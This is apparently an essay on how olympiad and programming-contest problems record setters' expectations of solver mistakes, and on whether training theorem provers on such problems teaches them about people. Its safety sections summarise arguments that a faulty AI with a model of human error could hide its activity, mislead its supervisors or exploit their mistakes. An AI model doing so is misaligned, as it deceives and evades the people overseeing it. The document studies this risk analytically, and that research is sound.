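# Competition problems as a record of expected human mistakes, and what provers learn from them

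## Competition problems, provers and the worry about models of humans

Competition problems are self-contained tasks in mathematics or programming, written for people to solve under a time limit. Their writers usually know a good deal about how solvers go wrong, and some problems use that knowledge by including a tempting wrong answer, an irrelevant detail, or a test input that defeats a particular bad method. The same problems have become common training material for AI systems that prove theorems. Some safety researchers have hoped that a system strong in mathematics and trained on little else would stay ignorant of people, and so be less able to deceive them. If the problems contain a record of expected human mistakes, training on them may reduce that ignorance, though hardly anyone has measured by how much.

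### Two kinds of contest

The best-known contest in mathematics is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which dates from 1959 and admits up to six school students per country. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours, books and calculators stay outside, and a solution earns up to seven points. What contestants hand in is a written argument; a bare answer is worth little. One of the older problems runs as follows. A triangle has sides of length $a$, $b$ and $c$. Show that, whatever its shape,

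$$3abc\ \ge\ (b+c-a)\,a^2+(c+a-b)\,b^2+(a+b-c)\,c^2.$$

School algebra is enough, once one notices that the left side minus the right side equals

$$\tfrac12\left[(b+c-a)(b-c)^2+(c+a-b)(c-a)^2+(a+b-c)(a-b)^2\right].$$

Squares are never negative, and any two sides of a triangle together exceed the third, so no term in the sum is negative, which completes the proof. The hard part is finding this proof, and a contestant can fill pages without doing so.

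Setters are the people who write or select problems. At the IMO, each country except the host may submit up to six new problems with solutions, a committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and a jury of team leaders picks the final six. The leaders also assess their own contestants' scripts, so they see firsthand how good students fail on the problems they chose.

In a programming contest, a submitted program should print the right output for every input that fits the problem's stated format and limits. Judges cannot try every such input. They run the program on a separate set of test data prepared in advance, as Ateneo ICPC's *Contest Rules* explain for one university's round of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). The verdicts in ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025) include "Wrong Answer", "Runtime Error" for a crash, and "Time Limit Exceeded" for a program that runs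 too long on even one test. A wrong program passes unless some test breaks it, so a problem setter who wants to keep out a popular wrong method does best to anticipate it and write a test against it.

### Formal statements, proof checkers and provers

A formal statement is a mathematical claim in a language so precise that software can check every step of its proof. Lean is a leading language of this kind. In Lean, the triangle problem becomes a declaration of three real numbers, a list of hypotheses about them and a goal, the inequality. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* how a proof is built. The user applies tactics, small programs that each change the list of open goals. Lean assembles these steps into one complete logical object. The proof checker, a trusted core program called the kernel, then verifies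 this object and rejects even a plausible argument if it has a gap.

The checker cannot confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the contest problem. A person still has to read the statement and understand its terms, as a mathematician points out in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

A prover is an AI system trained to produce mathematical proofs, and the provers that matter most for this question write proofs that software can check. OpenAI built an early one that handled the triangle problem in a single command. According to the forum post *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, the prover called a Lean tactic for nonlinear arithmetic and supplied three hints: the squares of $b-a$, $c-b$ and $c-a$ are not negative. Those are the same three squares that carry the proof by hand. (One reader of the post complained, with some justice, that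 the tactic had done most of the work.)

Provers typically begin as language models trained on text and code, and are then trained on formal proofs written by people. The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The software draws a formal statement from a large collection. The prover proposes a proof, whole or tactic by tactic, and the checker runs it. A proof that passes earns a reward and joins the training data, and an update to the network makes similar moves more likely. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, call this a self-improvement loop. Their software favors statements at the edge of the prover's current ability, giving less weight to those the prover has proved several times in a row and those it has never proved.

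The details of the reward vary. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) gives the success reward only when Lean has validated the entire proof, while Hubert and colleagues subtract one point per tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. In both cases, no person grades anything in the training loop. Provers trained this way perform well. With a companion program for geometry, the prover of Hubert and colleagues reached silver-medal level on the 2024 olympiad, and Kripner and Straka cite a score of 99.6% for another prover, Seed-Prover, on the test portion of a standard benchmark that draws on olympiads and undergraduate courses.

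### Why some researchers want systems that do not model people

A human model is any part of an AI system that represents how people think, judge or behave. Most proposals for safe AI rely on one, because they ask the system to learn what people want from what people say, choose or approve. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued for putting more effort into developing safe AI without human models. Kumar worked at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group.

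Much of their case concerns what happens after something else has gone wrong. Suppose the designers have a sound theory of safe AI but make an ordinary programming mistake when they build the system. The mistake changes how the system's behaviour depends on its knowledge, in a way nobody planned. If that knowledge concerns puzzles, the misbehaviour will probably concern puzzles too, but if it includes what people value and fear, the misbehaviour can depend on that as well. Their toy example is a flipped sign in the system's objective. A machine that optimises for wrong answers to puzzles is useless, but one that optimises for the opposite of what people want is about the worst machine anyone could build.

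Manipulation is the part of the argument that bears on competition problems. A faulty system might hide its activity, break into computers or mislead the people who supervise it. All of this gets easier, Kumar and Garrabrant write, with a good psychological model of humans, from which the system can infer what mistakes people might make and what loopholes they might overlook. They consider a system that models people accurately to be only a small design change away from one that manipulates them. (They also argue that human models make human checks on a system's output less independent.)

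This is an argument about relative risk, which they say is not meant to be decisive, and it includes no experiment. A system could also do harm without understanding psychology. Many security holes are plain errors in code, and a machine could find them without knowing who wrote the code or why. Ignorance of people would remove only one family of dangerous abilities, those that work through human error.

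Theorem proving seems well suited to such a system. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) called the idea STEM AI. It involves training a model purely on abstract science, engineering and mathematics, and using transparency tools to make sure that it reasons about nothing else. He expected such a model to be much less able to deceive people than one with complex models of their behaviour. But he thought that, pushed far enough, the best systems of this kind would probably still develop goals that conflict with ours. He also noted that they could not help with research on aligning AI with people, because their safety depends on not modelling people.

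When OpenAI announced its olympiad prover, one commenter under the forum post called the research very harmful and asked OpenAI to stop. Another replied that, from a safety point of view, this was some of the best work on making AI more capable, and cited both STEM AI and Kumar and Garrabrant. The reply doesn't mention that, according to the post, the prover had trained on 300 billion tokens (word fragments) from a crawl of the web before it saw any mathematics, which exposed it to an enormous amount of human behaviour. More recent work has moved further from the ideal of avoiding models of humans, and OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that they had deliberately used general-purpose methods on olympiad problems.

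The traps in contest problems could add little to what a model trained on web text already learns about people. This information matters most for the system that Hubinger had in mind, whose designers include the problems in its training data but exclude everything else about people.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a remedy that doesn't rely on ignorance. The proposed system has no goals of its own and distinguishes between a statement being true and somebody asserting it, because people can lie or be misguided. Such a system would have to represent human error in some form. Its safety would depend on having no goal for which to use that knowledge.

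### The remark about puzzles

Kumar and Garrabrant discuss difficulties with their own proposal at length in their essay. They give theorem proving as an example of a task that is independent of humans, and ask how anyone would use success at it to bring about a better future. A few lines later, they concede that even tasks of this sort "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations", and that highly abstract ones such as puzzle solving contain information about whoever designed the puzzles.

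The question of what provers learn from competition problems starts with that concession, which is very short and includes no estimate of how much information leaks and no worked example. Their stated concern is greatest for puzzles that encode a more obviously human problem, such as the layout of a city's transit system, and an olympiad inequality is much less obviously human. They also refer to the designers, whereas the danger they describe under manipulation comes from knowing the mistakes of the people a system might fool. Connecting the two takes an extra step. Designers of competition problems have expectations about solvers, so information about the designer can indirectly include information about the solver.

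The triangle problem shows how faint such a trace can be. The inequality holds for any three non-negative numbers, so it doesn't need the triangle condition, but the condition makes the short proof work. Somebody chose to give it to contestants, possibly to help them. A very attentive reader might infer something about what the setter thought students could manage, but might just as easily infer nothing.

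### A bat and a ball

A bat and a ball cost a dollar and ten cents together. The bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind for a great many people is ten cents. But then the bat would cost a dollar and ten cents by itself, and the pair a dollar and twenty. If the ball costs $x$ dollars, then $x+(x+1)=1.10$, so $x=0.05$, five cents. In Lean the claim could look like this:

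```lean
theorem ball_price (ball bat : ℝ)
    (total : ball + bat = 1.10)
    (difference : bat = ball + 1) :
    ball = 0.05
```

No proof exists if the last line gives the ball's price as 0.10. Subtracting the dollar from the total to get the price of the ball is therefore a dead end, an approach that cannot lead to a proof, whoever tries it. A prover that has met many such problems may get good at avoiding dead ends. This is knowledge about arithmetic rather than about people, since the checker rejects seven cents in the same way as ten.

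To a psychologist the two wrong answers are very different, because people give one very often and the other almost never. An error model is a model of humans that predicts which mistakes people make, on which problems and how often. A complete map of the dead ends would not provide an error model. It would list infinitely many wrong prices for the ball without showing which one people usually give, and it would omit the mistakes of people who set up the right equation but then got the algebra wrong, because their approach was sound.

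Predicting a person's mistake is different from exploiting it. Exploitation means choosing an output because it makes a person err in a way that serves the system's objective. Suppose a system is rewarded whenever a hurried reader marks its answer as correct. It exploits the reader if it writes "ten cents" because it predicts the reader will mark that as correct, but not if it writes the same answer because it got the sum wrong. A teacher who warns a class about the ten-cent answer uses the same error model to help students avoid the mistake.

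People can easily mistake evidence of one of these abilities for evidence of another, especially when a machine looks hostile. In some ICPC problems, the contestant's program exchanges messages with a judge program. ICPC warns that the judge program may behave adversarially, adapting the input it sends to the contestant's earlier output to expose errors. It can do this by reacting to the output alone, with no representation of the person who wrote the code, even though it resembles a cunning opponent who knows how programmers think. Whether the setter who wrote the judge program had programmers' typical mistakes in mind is a separate question.

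### From the setter to the use

For a setter's knowledge of people to become a danger to people by way of a prover, it has to survive four transfers.

- **Setter to problem.** The setter's expectation has to leave a mark on the problem, in its numbers, its wording, its answer options or its tests.
- **Problem to training data.** The mark has to outlast whatever happens to the problem on the way into the collection. The Lean version of the bat-and-ball question has lost the shop-counter wording that hurries people along, but it keeps 1.10 and 1, the two numbers that make the wrong subtraction so inviting.
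- **Data to learned knowledge.** Training has to turn the mark into a prediction about people. A reward for checked proofs pays for getting the algebra right, and a prover can collect it without ever representing who gets the algebra wrong.
- **Knowledge to use.** The system needs both an occasion and an incentive to act on the prediction. A prover whose output goes only to a proof checker has nobody to fool.

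A break at any one of these points closes this route but leaves the others open, including ordinary human text, which is by far the widest.

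## How mathematics problems are built around expected mistakes

A trap is a feature of a problem that leads many solvers to a wrong answer or a method that fails. Some traps are unintentional, and many good problems have none.

### Wrong options and convenient numbers

In a multiple-choice contest, the setter has to write the wrong answers as well as the right one. Test writers call these wrong answers distractors and usually choose them to match likely mistakes.

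*Problem Design for Multiple Choice Questions* (Khovanova, 2010) discusses a problem from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) in which a faulty method gives the right answer. Tina picks two different numbers at random from 1 to 5, and Sergio picks one number at random from 1 to 10. Students must find the probability that Sergio's number is larger than the sum of Tina's numbers. The options were 2/5, 9/20, 1/2, 11/20 and 24/25. Some of Khovanova's students reasoned that Tina's sum is 6 on average and that Sergio's number is larger than 6 with probability 4/10, so the answer is 2/5. That answer is correct, but one cannot in general replace a random quantity with its average.

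The shortcut of using Tina's average sum works with the original numbers. If her sum is $s$, Sergio beats it with $10-s$ of his ten numbers, so his chance is $(10-s)/10$. This is linear in $s$, so putting her average sum into the formula gives the same answer as averaging his chances over all her sums. One of Khovanova's readers showed that the shortcut can fail by giving Tina the numbers 0, 1, 3, 4 and 7. Her average sum is still 6, so the shortcut still gives 40/100. But 4 and 7 make 11, for which the formula gives Sergio a chance of −1/10, when his real chance is zero. That pair is one of ten, so the true answer is 1/100 higher, or 41/100.

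Khovanova calls the original a design flaw, since it rewards students who misunderstand the problem and saves them time as well. A good designer, in her view, arranges the numbers so that the mistaken method leads to a wrong answer, and puts that answer on the list. With the altered numbers and both 2/5 and 41/100 among the options, the problem would contain a record of one specific human mistake. The version that students sat contains no such record, because the good and the bad method end at the same option. (Another reader pointed out that an argument very like the shortcut is valid, and rather elegant, once one says why averaging is allowed.)

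Khovanova's *Metasolving AMC 8* describes how a solver named Sergei tried to guess the answers to an AMC paper from the choices alone. For one problem, the choices were 1/2, 2/5, 5/4, 5/3 and 5/2. He eliminated 1/2 because it was the only one without a 5. The fractions 2/5 and 5/2 are inverses, which suggested that the organisers expected some students to turn the right answer upside down. Since 5/4 and 5/3 looked more like miscalculations of 5/2 than of 2/5, he chose 5/2, which was correct. Over the whole paper, however, he did little better than chance. One person's attempt at one paper is weak evidence, but the result is plausible because well-chosen wrong answers also make the right one harder to guess.

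Strong students can have characteristic mistakes too. A comment under Khovanova's post on design recalls a problem in which a regular tetrahedron is glued onto one of the triangular sides of a pyramid with a square base and four equilateral sides, and students must count the faces of the new solid. Adding five and four and subtracting the two glued faces gives seven, but the correct answer is five because two pairs of neighbouring faces lie in the same plane and merge. According to the comment, answering correctly correlated negatively with the score on the whole test. This is hearsay, and the comment gives no figure, but if it is true, a model of solvers based only on the assumption that better students make fewer mistakes would have predicted the opposite.

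### Red herrings

A red herring is information or structure that looks useful but isn't. In *What Is Red Herring?*, Bogomolny treats it as a respectable device because it makes solvers work out what matters before they start calculating. One of his examples is an inequality from the 1964 olympiad about the sides of a triangle. The inequality holds without the triangle condition, but the short proof relies on it, so the condition can distract one solver and help another.

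A more recent case is Problem 1 of the 2025 olympiad. It concerns the points $(a,b)$ with positive whole-number coordinates and $a+b\le n+1$, which form a triangle with $n$ points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of this triangle. If every point lies on at least one of $n$ different lines, how many of those lines can be sunny?

Chen (2025), in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, hardly uses sunny lines, although the natural reaction is to study them. The boundary of the triangle has $3(n-1)$ points, and a line that doesn't run along a side meets at most two of them. If no line ran along a side, the $n$ lines would cover at most $2n$ boundary points. Covering them all would then require $2n\ge 3(n-1)$, so $n\le 3$. For $n\ge 4$, some line therefore runs along a side. This line is not sunny, and removing it leaves the same problem with a smaller triangle. Repeating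 this reduces the problem to $n=3$, where checking the few remaining cases by hand gives 0, 1 or 3 sunny lines. Chen remarks that the concept of a sunny line is not that important to the problem. It doesn't quite fit Bogomolny's definition of a red herring, because the question asks for the number of sunny lines, so the term can't be deleted.

### Turbo the snail

The trap in Problem 5 of the 2024 olympiad concerns the size of the answer. Turbo the snail must get from the top row to the bottom row of a board with 2024 rows and 2023 columns. The board hides 2022 monsters, exactly one in every row except the first and the last, and no two in the same column. Turbo starts each attempt anywhere in the top row and moves one square at a time, up, down or sideways. When he meets a monster, the attempt ends and he starts again from the top, remembering every square he has visited. Contestants must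 find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he can reach the bottom row.

The monsters occupy 2022 different columns, so exactly one column is empty, and Turbo could try the columns one by one. That takes up to 2023 attempts. This is clearly wasteful, so solvers naturally look for a strategy that needs fewer attempts, but still a number that grows with the board.

A group of experienced solvers recorded themselves doing this. In *IMO 2024 Livesolve (Day 2)*, David reports that they began with small boards, where two columns seemed to need two attempts and three columns three. They then noticed that monsters can block nearly every column only by lining up along diagonals, and that Turbo could search for the gap by halving the range each time. For 2023 columns, this takes roughly eleven attempts. They also had an argument that fewer attempts would not be enough, and declared the problem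 solved before learning that the answer was different.

The answer is three, and *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2024) shows that the same is true for every board of this shape with at least four rows. The answers for the small cases are 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on, but a solver who stops after two cases sees only an increase.

Turbo cannot guarantee success in two attempts. He may meet a monster on the first square he enters in row 2. On his next attempt he has to enter row 3 from another square of row 2, and the first square he reaches in row 3 may hold that row's monster.

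Turbo starts by walking along row 2 until he finds its monster. Suppose it is in column $k$, away from the edges of the board. The rest of column $k$ is safe, because a column has at most one monster. On his second attempt, Turbo goes down column $k-1$ to row 3, steps sideways into column $k$ and goes straight to the bottom. Only a monster in row 3 and column $k-1$ can stop him. If there is one, row 3 has no other monster, so the mirror-image route through column $k+1$ works on the third attempt.

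If the monster in row 2 is at the edge, say in column 1, Turbo can pass it on only one side and needs another idea. He enters row 2 in column 2 and descends a staircase, alternating one step right and one step down. If the staircase has no monsters, he reaches the bottom row and wins on the second attempt. Otherwise he meets a monster in some row $r$. On the third attempt he follows the part of the staircase he knows is safe to the column just left of that monster, then drops into row $r$ if he isn't there already. Row $r$ has no other monster, so he can walk left to column 1. The monster in that column is above him in row 2, so he can run down to the bottom.

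Turbo can walk along the diagonal of monsters and test square after square in a single attempt, since only a monster ends it. David's group had assumed that he must cross the diagonal and learns one thing each time he does. Chen adds that no strategy can rely on the monsters' positions alone. Turbo must also remember which squares are safe, and a solver who sees the problem as a hunt for monsters could easily forget this.

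*Report on the 65th Annual International Mathematical Olympiad* (Bajnok, Berman and Treviño, 2025) reports that 154 of the 609 contestants got all seven points, 97 got one point and 316 got none, with a mean of 2.246. David had thought it very easy to get stuck on the halving idea, but decided he was wrong because the scores put the problem on the easier side for its position. The scores don't really settle how easy it was to get stuck there, since a zero can mean either an elegant false proof or an empty page.

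### Matilda's tiles

In Problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad, Matilda places rectangular tiles on a 2025 by 2025 grid of squares. The tiles may differ in size but may not overlap, and they must leave exactly one uncovered square, or hole, in every row and every column. What is the smallest number of tiles she needs?

The obvious place for the holes is the diagonal. Each row then needs one strip to the left of its hole and one to the right, except that the first row has nothing on the left and the last row nothing on the right. An $n$ by $n$ grid therefore takes $2n-2$ tiles, or 4048 for $n=2025$, which is the minimum when the holes are on the diagonal. Small cases also make the diagonal look like the best choice, because for $n=1$, 2 and 3 the formula gives 0, 2 and 4, which are the minimums over all arrangements.

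At $n=4$ the formula gives six, but five tiles are enough. In this picture each letter is a tile and each dot a hole:

```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

In *IMO 2025 Q6*, Low describes believing the diagonal answer at first and failing to prove it. Low then noticed that a tile can touch at most four holes, one on each side. The strips in the diagonal arrangement touch only two each, while tile C above touches four. This led Low to the four-by-four pattern and then to a second false pattern, which treats each four-by-four block as a single square and repeats the arrangement on a larger scale. For a 16 by 16 grid, this second pattern takes 25 tiles, which is fewer than the diagonal's 30 but more than the minimum of 21.

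More data can make a wrong conjecture look more convincing. In *Vibe Reasoning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model compute the exact minimum number of tiles for $n$ from 2 to 8, which gave 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11. The model conjectured $(3n-1)/2$, rounded down. This formula fits all seven values but fails at $n = 9$, where it gives 13 although 12 tiles are enough. For $n = 2025$, it would give 3037.

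Another false step is harder to spot. Each row and column has exactly one hole, so one can reorder the columns until all the holes lie on the diagonal. This can split tiles, because the columns a tile covers must be adjacent. In the four-by-four picture, the reordering sends columns 2 and 3 to opposite ends of the grid and splits tile C in half. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) prints a model's solution that wrongly argues that the tiles move intact with the columns.

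The best arrangement for $n=k^2$ extends the picture. It uses $(k-1)^2$ square tiles of side $k$, fitted together like pinwheels around the holes, and $4(k-1)$ smaller pieces along the edges of the grid. That makes

$$(k-1)^2+4(k-1)=k^2+2k-3$$

tiles. With $k=45$ there are 1936 large squares and 176 edge pieces, 2112 in all. (Chen reports that the same pattern covers the floor of the airport nearest to the exam site.)

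To prove that fewer tiles cannot work, one marks certain squares so that no tile can contain two of them, then counts the marks. Let $p$ be the length of the longest chain of holes that runs down and to the right. Label every hole with the length of the longest such chain ending there. Holes with the same label cannot follow one another down and to the right, so they form a chain that runs down and to the left. There are $p$ labels for $n$ holes, so some label belongs to $q$ holes with $pq\ge n$. The longest chain contains one hole with each label, so the two chains share a hole. This slightly sharpens the Erdős–Szekeres theorem, a classic result about rising and falling sequences.

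Extended to the edges, the two chains cut the grid into a top, a right, a bottom and a left region. For a hole in the top region, mark the square above it; for a hole in the right region, the square to its right; and so on. A hole on one of the chains borders two regions and gets two marks, and the hole where they cross gets four. That makes $n+p+q+1$ marks. At most four of them fall outside the grid, because each edge of the grid has only one hole next to it. Now take two holes in the top region. Any rectangle that contains the squares above both also contains the higher of the two holes, so no tile can do it. A similar check works for every other pair of marks. The number of tiles is therefore at least

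$$n+p+q-3\ \ge\ n+2\sqrt{n}-3,$$

because $p+q\ge 2\sqrt{pq}$. For $n=2025$ this is $2025+90-3=2112$.

Chen's notes give the same answer and the general formula $n+2\sqrt n-3$, rounded up. In *Formalization of IMO 2025 P6 (the Matilda problem)* (2026), lean-tom announced a complete Lean proof of about 4,700 lines that also uses the Erdős–Szekeres theorem.

Only six of about 600 contestants solved the problem at the olympiad, according to Wu and colleagues. The IMO's *Results* puts the total that year at 630. Again, the figures don't include how many contestants answered 4048.

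Both problems include the year, but its value matters only in the tile problem. Turbo's answer would be the same for nearly any board size, not just one based on 2024. In the tile problem, the neat arrangement depends on 2025 being a perfect square, so a contestant who had learned from older problems to ignore the year would have missed a clue.

### How well setters foresee mistakes

Olympiad officials write down some of what they expect in a marking scheme, which lists how many points each kind of partial progress earns. Chen helped write and apply these schemes at the 2024 and 2025 IMOs as a coordinator, one of the people who mark the scripts and settle each score with the contestant's team leader. In *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), Chen explains that coordinators start by attempting the problem themselves and must finish the scheme before they see any scripts.

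Chen marked the Turbo problem in 2024. The first draft of the marking scheme took nearly a whole day. The task became manageable once his team worked out that every successful strategy is a variation on the same idea, which is that when the first monster turns up in an awkward place near the edge, the second attempt has to trace a staircase. They could therefore plan for correct solutions without knowing anything about the contestants. The scheme had items labelled A to K, but only two mattered for almost all scripts, one for the idea behind the easy case and one for the idea behind the hard case. Most scripts earned zero, one or seven points. Chen is deliberately vague about the details, but he mentions no item for the halving argument that had misled David's group.

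Chen worked with the 2025 marking scheme for Problem 3. In that problem, a function $f$ from positive integers to positive integers is "bonza" if $f(a)$ divides $b^a-f(b)^{f(a)}$ for all $a$ and $b$, and contestants must find the smallest $c$ such that $f(n)\le cn$ for every bonza $f$ and all $n$. The answer is 4. Chen thought the scheme was fine overall, but the coordinators had spent a lot of time arguing about one deduction that, as far as he can tell, never appeared in any script. The scheme also did not cover some errors that contestants did make. Some proved an important step only under an extra assumption, some got too low a value of $c$ through a small, repairable slip in counting factors of two, and some gave an example function that was correct except that $f(2)=8$.

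This last error is easy to understand in hindsight, but experts who had studied the problem closely, and whose job was to anticipate scripts, hadn't planned for it. The main bound in the solution allows $f(n)$ to be as large as four times the biggest power of two that divides $n$, which is 8 for $n=2$. But putting $a=b=2$ into the definition shows that $f(2)$ must divide 4. A contestant who applies the bound everywhere misses this one exception.

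Juries can also misjudge difficulty. Chen solved Problem 3 within an hour and concluded that it was far easier than the jury had expected. The score needed for a gold medal rose from 29 in 2024 to 35 in 2025, the value of five complete solutions. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) finds only one hard problem that year instead of the usual two, but it relies on Chen's difficulty ratings and so is not independent evidence.

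In *How I Write Math Contest Problems*, trangium, who writes most of the problems for the University of Virginia's mathematics tournament, reports a similar bias. Setters underestimate difficulty because they already know the trick, trangium explains, and a contest of ten to fifteen problems has to move about two places towards the easy end to come out right. The essay ranks clarity first, then quality, then the spread of difficulty and subjects. It has a lot about which students can start a problem and which will find it routine, but almost nothing about which wrong answers they will give. This is one setter's account, but it suggests that a setter can know solvers quite well without a detailed model of their errors.

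It is therefore difficult to tell from a problem whether its setters meant to invite a mistake. A distractor is fairly good evidence that they did, because somebody had to choose the wrong answer and print it. But in the tile problem, the proposers did not choose that the diagonal pattern would give the correct answer up to $n=3$; that follows from the mathematics. They may have liked the problem for this reason, or chosen 2025 over a general $k^2$ to avoid revealing that the number is a perfect square, or simply used the year, as setters often do.

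Many problems have no trap of this sort. Three of the twelve problems from 2024 and 2025 ask only for a proof, so contestants have no answer to get wrong, although they can still choose a method that fails. One is the 2025 geometry problem, for which the coordinators joked that it was impossible to write a false conjecture. Another, Problem 3 of 2024, asks for a proof that every other term of a certain sequence eventually follows a repeating pattern. Far more people failed at it than at the snail problem, and 501 of the 609 contestants scored zero, so low scores don't show that a problem contains a tempting mistake.

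Outsiders see only part of what the officials know. The marking schemes are confidential, as *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* notes, and one participant in the discussion of the Lean proof says that most years have no official solutions document either. Unofficial marking schemes don't always agree. *QED-Nano*, a 2026 paper on training a small model to write proofs, compares two for the tile problem, and only one awards a point for restating the holes as a permutation. The public learns of a contestant's mistake, such as $f(2)=8$, only when a coordinator happens to write about it.

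## How programming contests record expected mistakes

Olympiad officials mostly keep what they know about likely mistakes in confidential marking schemes or in their heads. Programming contest setters have more reason to write it down, because they need tests that the bad methods they expect will fail. The obvious way to check such a test is to write a program that uses the bad method and run it on the test, and many setters do this and keep the program.

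### Wrong programs in the problem package

Setters share a problem as a package, a folder with the statement, the tests and the programs used for judging. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* specifies the layout of this folder for an online judging platform, with separate folders for correct and incorrect solutions. A program belongs in the folder `wrong_answer` if it gives a wrong answer on some test but never crashes or runs too long. Programs that are too slow go in another folder, and those that crash go in a third. Each test can also have a description file, hidden from contestants, that explains which edge case it checks.

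A package can therefore contain a mistake as working code, the input that exposes it, and a sentence explaining why. But only the correct solution and the tests are required.

The sample package in Kattis' *Directory structure* has four accepted programs and eleven rejected ones, five too slow and six wrong. Two of the wrong programs have file names that identify the mistake. `paul-unstable-sort.cpp` uses a sort that can reorder items that compare as equal, and `jeroen_parsingerror.java` evidently parses its input incorrectly. The other four file names have only a person's name and sometimes a number, so a reader would have to study the code to find the mistake.

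Codeforces, a large contest website, has its own system for preparing problems, called Polygon. More than 50,000 problems went through Polygon in 2023, according to MikeMirzayanov, who created both. Polygon checks solutions against tags that describe their role. In *Problem with Polygon system*, EbraM96 (2017) quotes a user's error message about a program that was tagged as the main solution but gave a wrong answer on test 5.

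Testers help setters think of more wrong methods. The tester nor, who has tested many Codeforces contests, advises testers to submit plausible shortcuts and heavily optimised brute-force programs before contestants see the problem. If a shortcut passes every test, the tester should either find an input that breaks it or prove it correct.

Many other tests are not aimed at a particular mistake. The Codeforces user nor recommends including every possible input up to some small size, as well as random inputs of the maximum size, and Polygon warns setters if no test reaches the limits of a variable. Test sets therefore contain both kinds of test, and it is often impossible to tell from an input file alone whether it was meant to catch a particular mistake.

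### A greedy program for making change

Suppose a problem gives a list of coin values and an amount, and asks for the smallest number of coins that make up the amount. A tempting method is to keep taking the largest coin that still fits. Programmers call this a greedy method, because it takes what looks best at each step and never reconsiders. In Python it might look like this:

```python
def fewest_coins(coins, amount):
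    used = 0
    for coin in sorted(coins, reverse=True):
        used += amount // coin
        amount %= coin
    return used
```

The program is correct for American coins worth 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, which may be why the method feels safe.

The setter starts with a correct program. It can fill in a table of the fewest coins for every amount, starting from $\text{best}(0)=0$ and using

$$\text{best}(a)=1+\min_{c\le a}\ \text{best}(a-c),$$

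where $c$ runs over the coin values. The setter then writes the greedy program and runs both on the draft tests. If all the tests use everyday coins, the two programs agree, and the greedy one would pass.

The setter looks for an input on which the greedy program and the correct one give different answers. With coins worth 1, 3 and 4, they give the same answer for every amount up to 5. For 6, the greedy program takes 4, 1 and 1 and prints 3, but the correct answer is 2, because two 3s make 6. The setter adds this input to the tests, puts the greedy program in `wrong_answer` and perhaps notes in the description file that taking the 4 is the mistake.

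Another contestant might write a program that tries every possible sequence of coins. Its answers are right, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the amount, so a test with a large amount makes it run out of time. The setter keeps adding tests in this way until every bad program fails at least one.

Readers can learn much less about people's mistakes from the test without the wrong program or the description. A program that uses each coin value at most once also fails on this input, since no selection of different coins adds up to 6. A program that uses only the largest coin and ones prints 3, as the greedy program does, so readers can't identify the mistake even from the wrong output.

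### Traces in the problem statement

A setter's expectations can also show in the limits on the input. *Automated Feedback Generation for Competition-Level Code* (Zhang, Li et al., 2022) discusses a Codeforces problem in which a program must determine whether a whole number $n$, which can be almost $10^{14}$, has an odd divisor greater than one. One contestant's program tried dividing by 3, 5, 7 and so on. For a large power of two, this takes tens of trillions of divisions, and the time limit is two seconds. Only powers of two have no such divisor, so the fast method halves $n$ until the result is odd and checks whether that is 1. An experienced contestant can guess from the limit on $n$ alone that the setter foresaw the slow search and wanted to rule it out.

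Zhang and colleagues describe the slow program as semantically correct, but the version they print has another error. Its loop stops before reaching $n$, so for $n=3$ it tries no divisors and answers no, even though 3 is an odd divisor of itself. The only feedback was that the program exceeded the time limit on test 2. Such a verdict can leave other mistakes in the same program unrecorded.

Zhang and colleagues also say that some contest problems have "lengthy descriptions designed to mislead contestants". In their example, toy cubes stand in columns in a box, and gravity switches from pulling down to pulling right. Contestants must print the new column heights. Sorting the original heights gives the answer, though the story makes simulating every cube's movement seem natural. The story resembles a red herring in mathematics more than a tempting wrong answer, because a careful simulation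 would also be correct. The claim that the setter meant to mislead is Zhang and colleagues' interpretation, and they quote no setter who confirms it.

### Hacks

A package can include only the mistakes that its setters and testers thought of. On Codeforces, contestants can expose others through hacks, which are inputs meant to make another contestant's program fail after it has passed the initial tests. A contestant earns points if a hack works and loses points if it doesn't. A successful hack records an error that the setters' tests missed.

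Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Codehacks*, collected the results of 1,002,339 hacking attempts from 1,647 Codeforces contests. They report that 42.1% succeeded, 39.2% failed, and 15.4% used an input that broke the problem's rules. The remaining few per cent had other outcomes, such as a crash in the program meant to generate the input. They also count 393,382 successes, which is 39.2% of the total rather than 42.1%, but by either figure about two attempts in five succeeded. Most successful hacks made the program give a wrong answer, and most of the rest made it run too long.

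Failed hacks are also informative, because in each one a contestant risked points on a wrong belief about someone else's program or about the input needed to break it. Hort and Moonen left these out. They also had to drop 104,765 successful hacks because Codeforces abbreviates long inputs. Making a program run out of time often takes a very long input, so such hacks are probably underrepresented in the final dataset, which has 288,617 hacks for 5,578 problems.

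A larger gap is the missing source code, which Hort and Moonen could match to only 2,196 hacked programs. For nearly all the other hacks, the dataset contains the problem and an input that broke a program, but not the program itself, which leaves the same ambiguity as the coin test on its own. Some hacks may also have been easy because the setter wrote few tests.

### Wrong submissions in AlphaCode's training data

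*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes CodeContests, a dataset assembled to train AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for writing contest programs. The dataset includes both correct and incorrect human submissions. Its training portion has 13,328 problems, with an average of about 920 submissions each. Only 27% of the C++ programs were correct, compared with 47% of the Python programs and 46% of the Java programs. That comes to roughly 590 wrong programs per problem, or nearly eight million in total.

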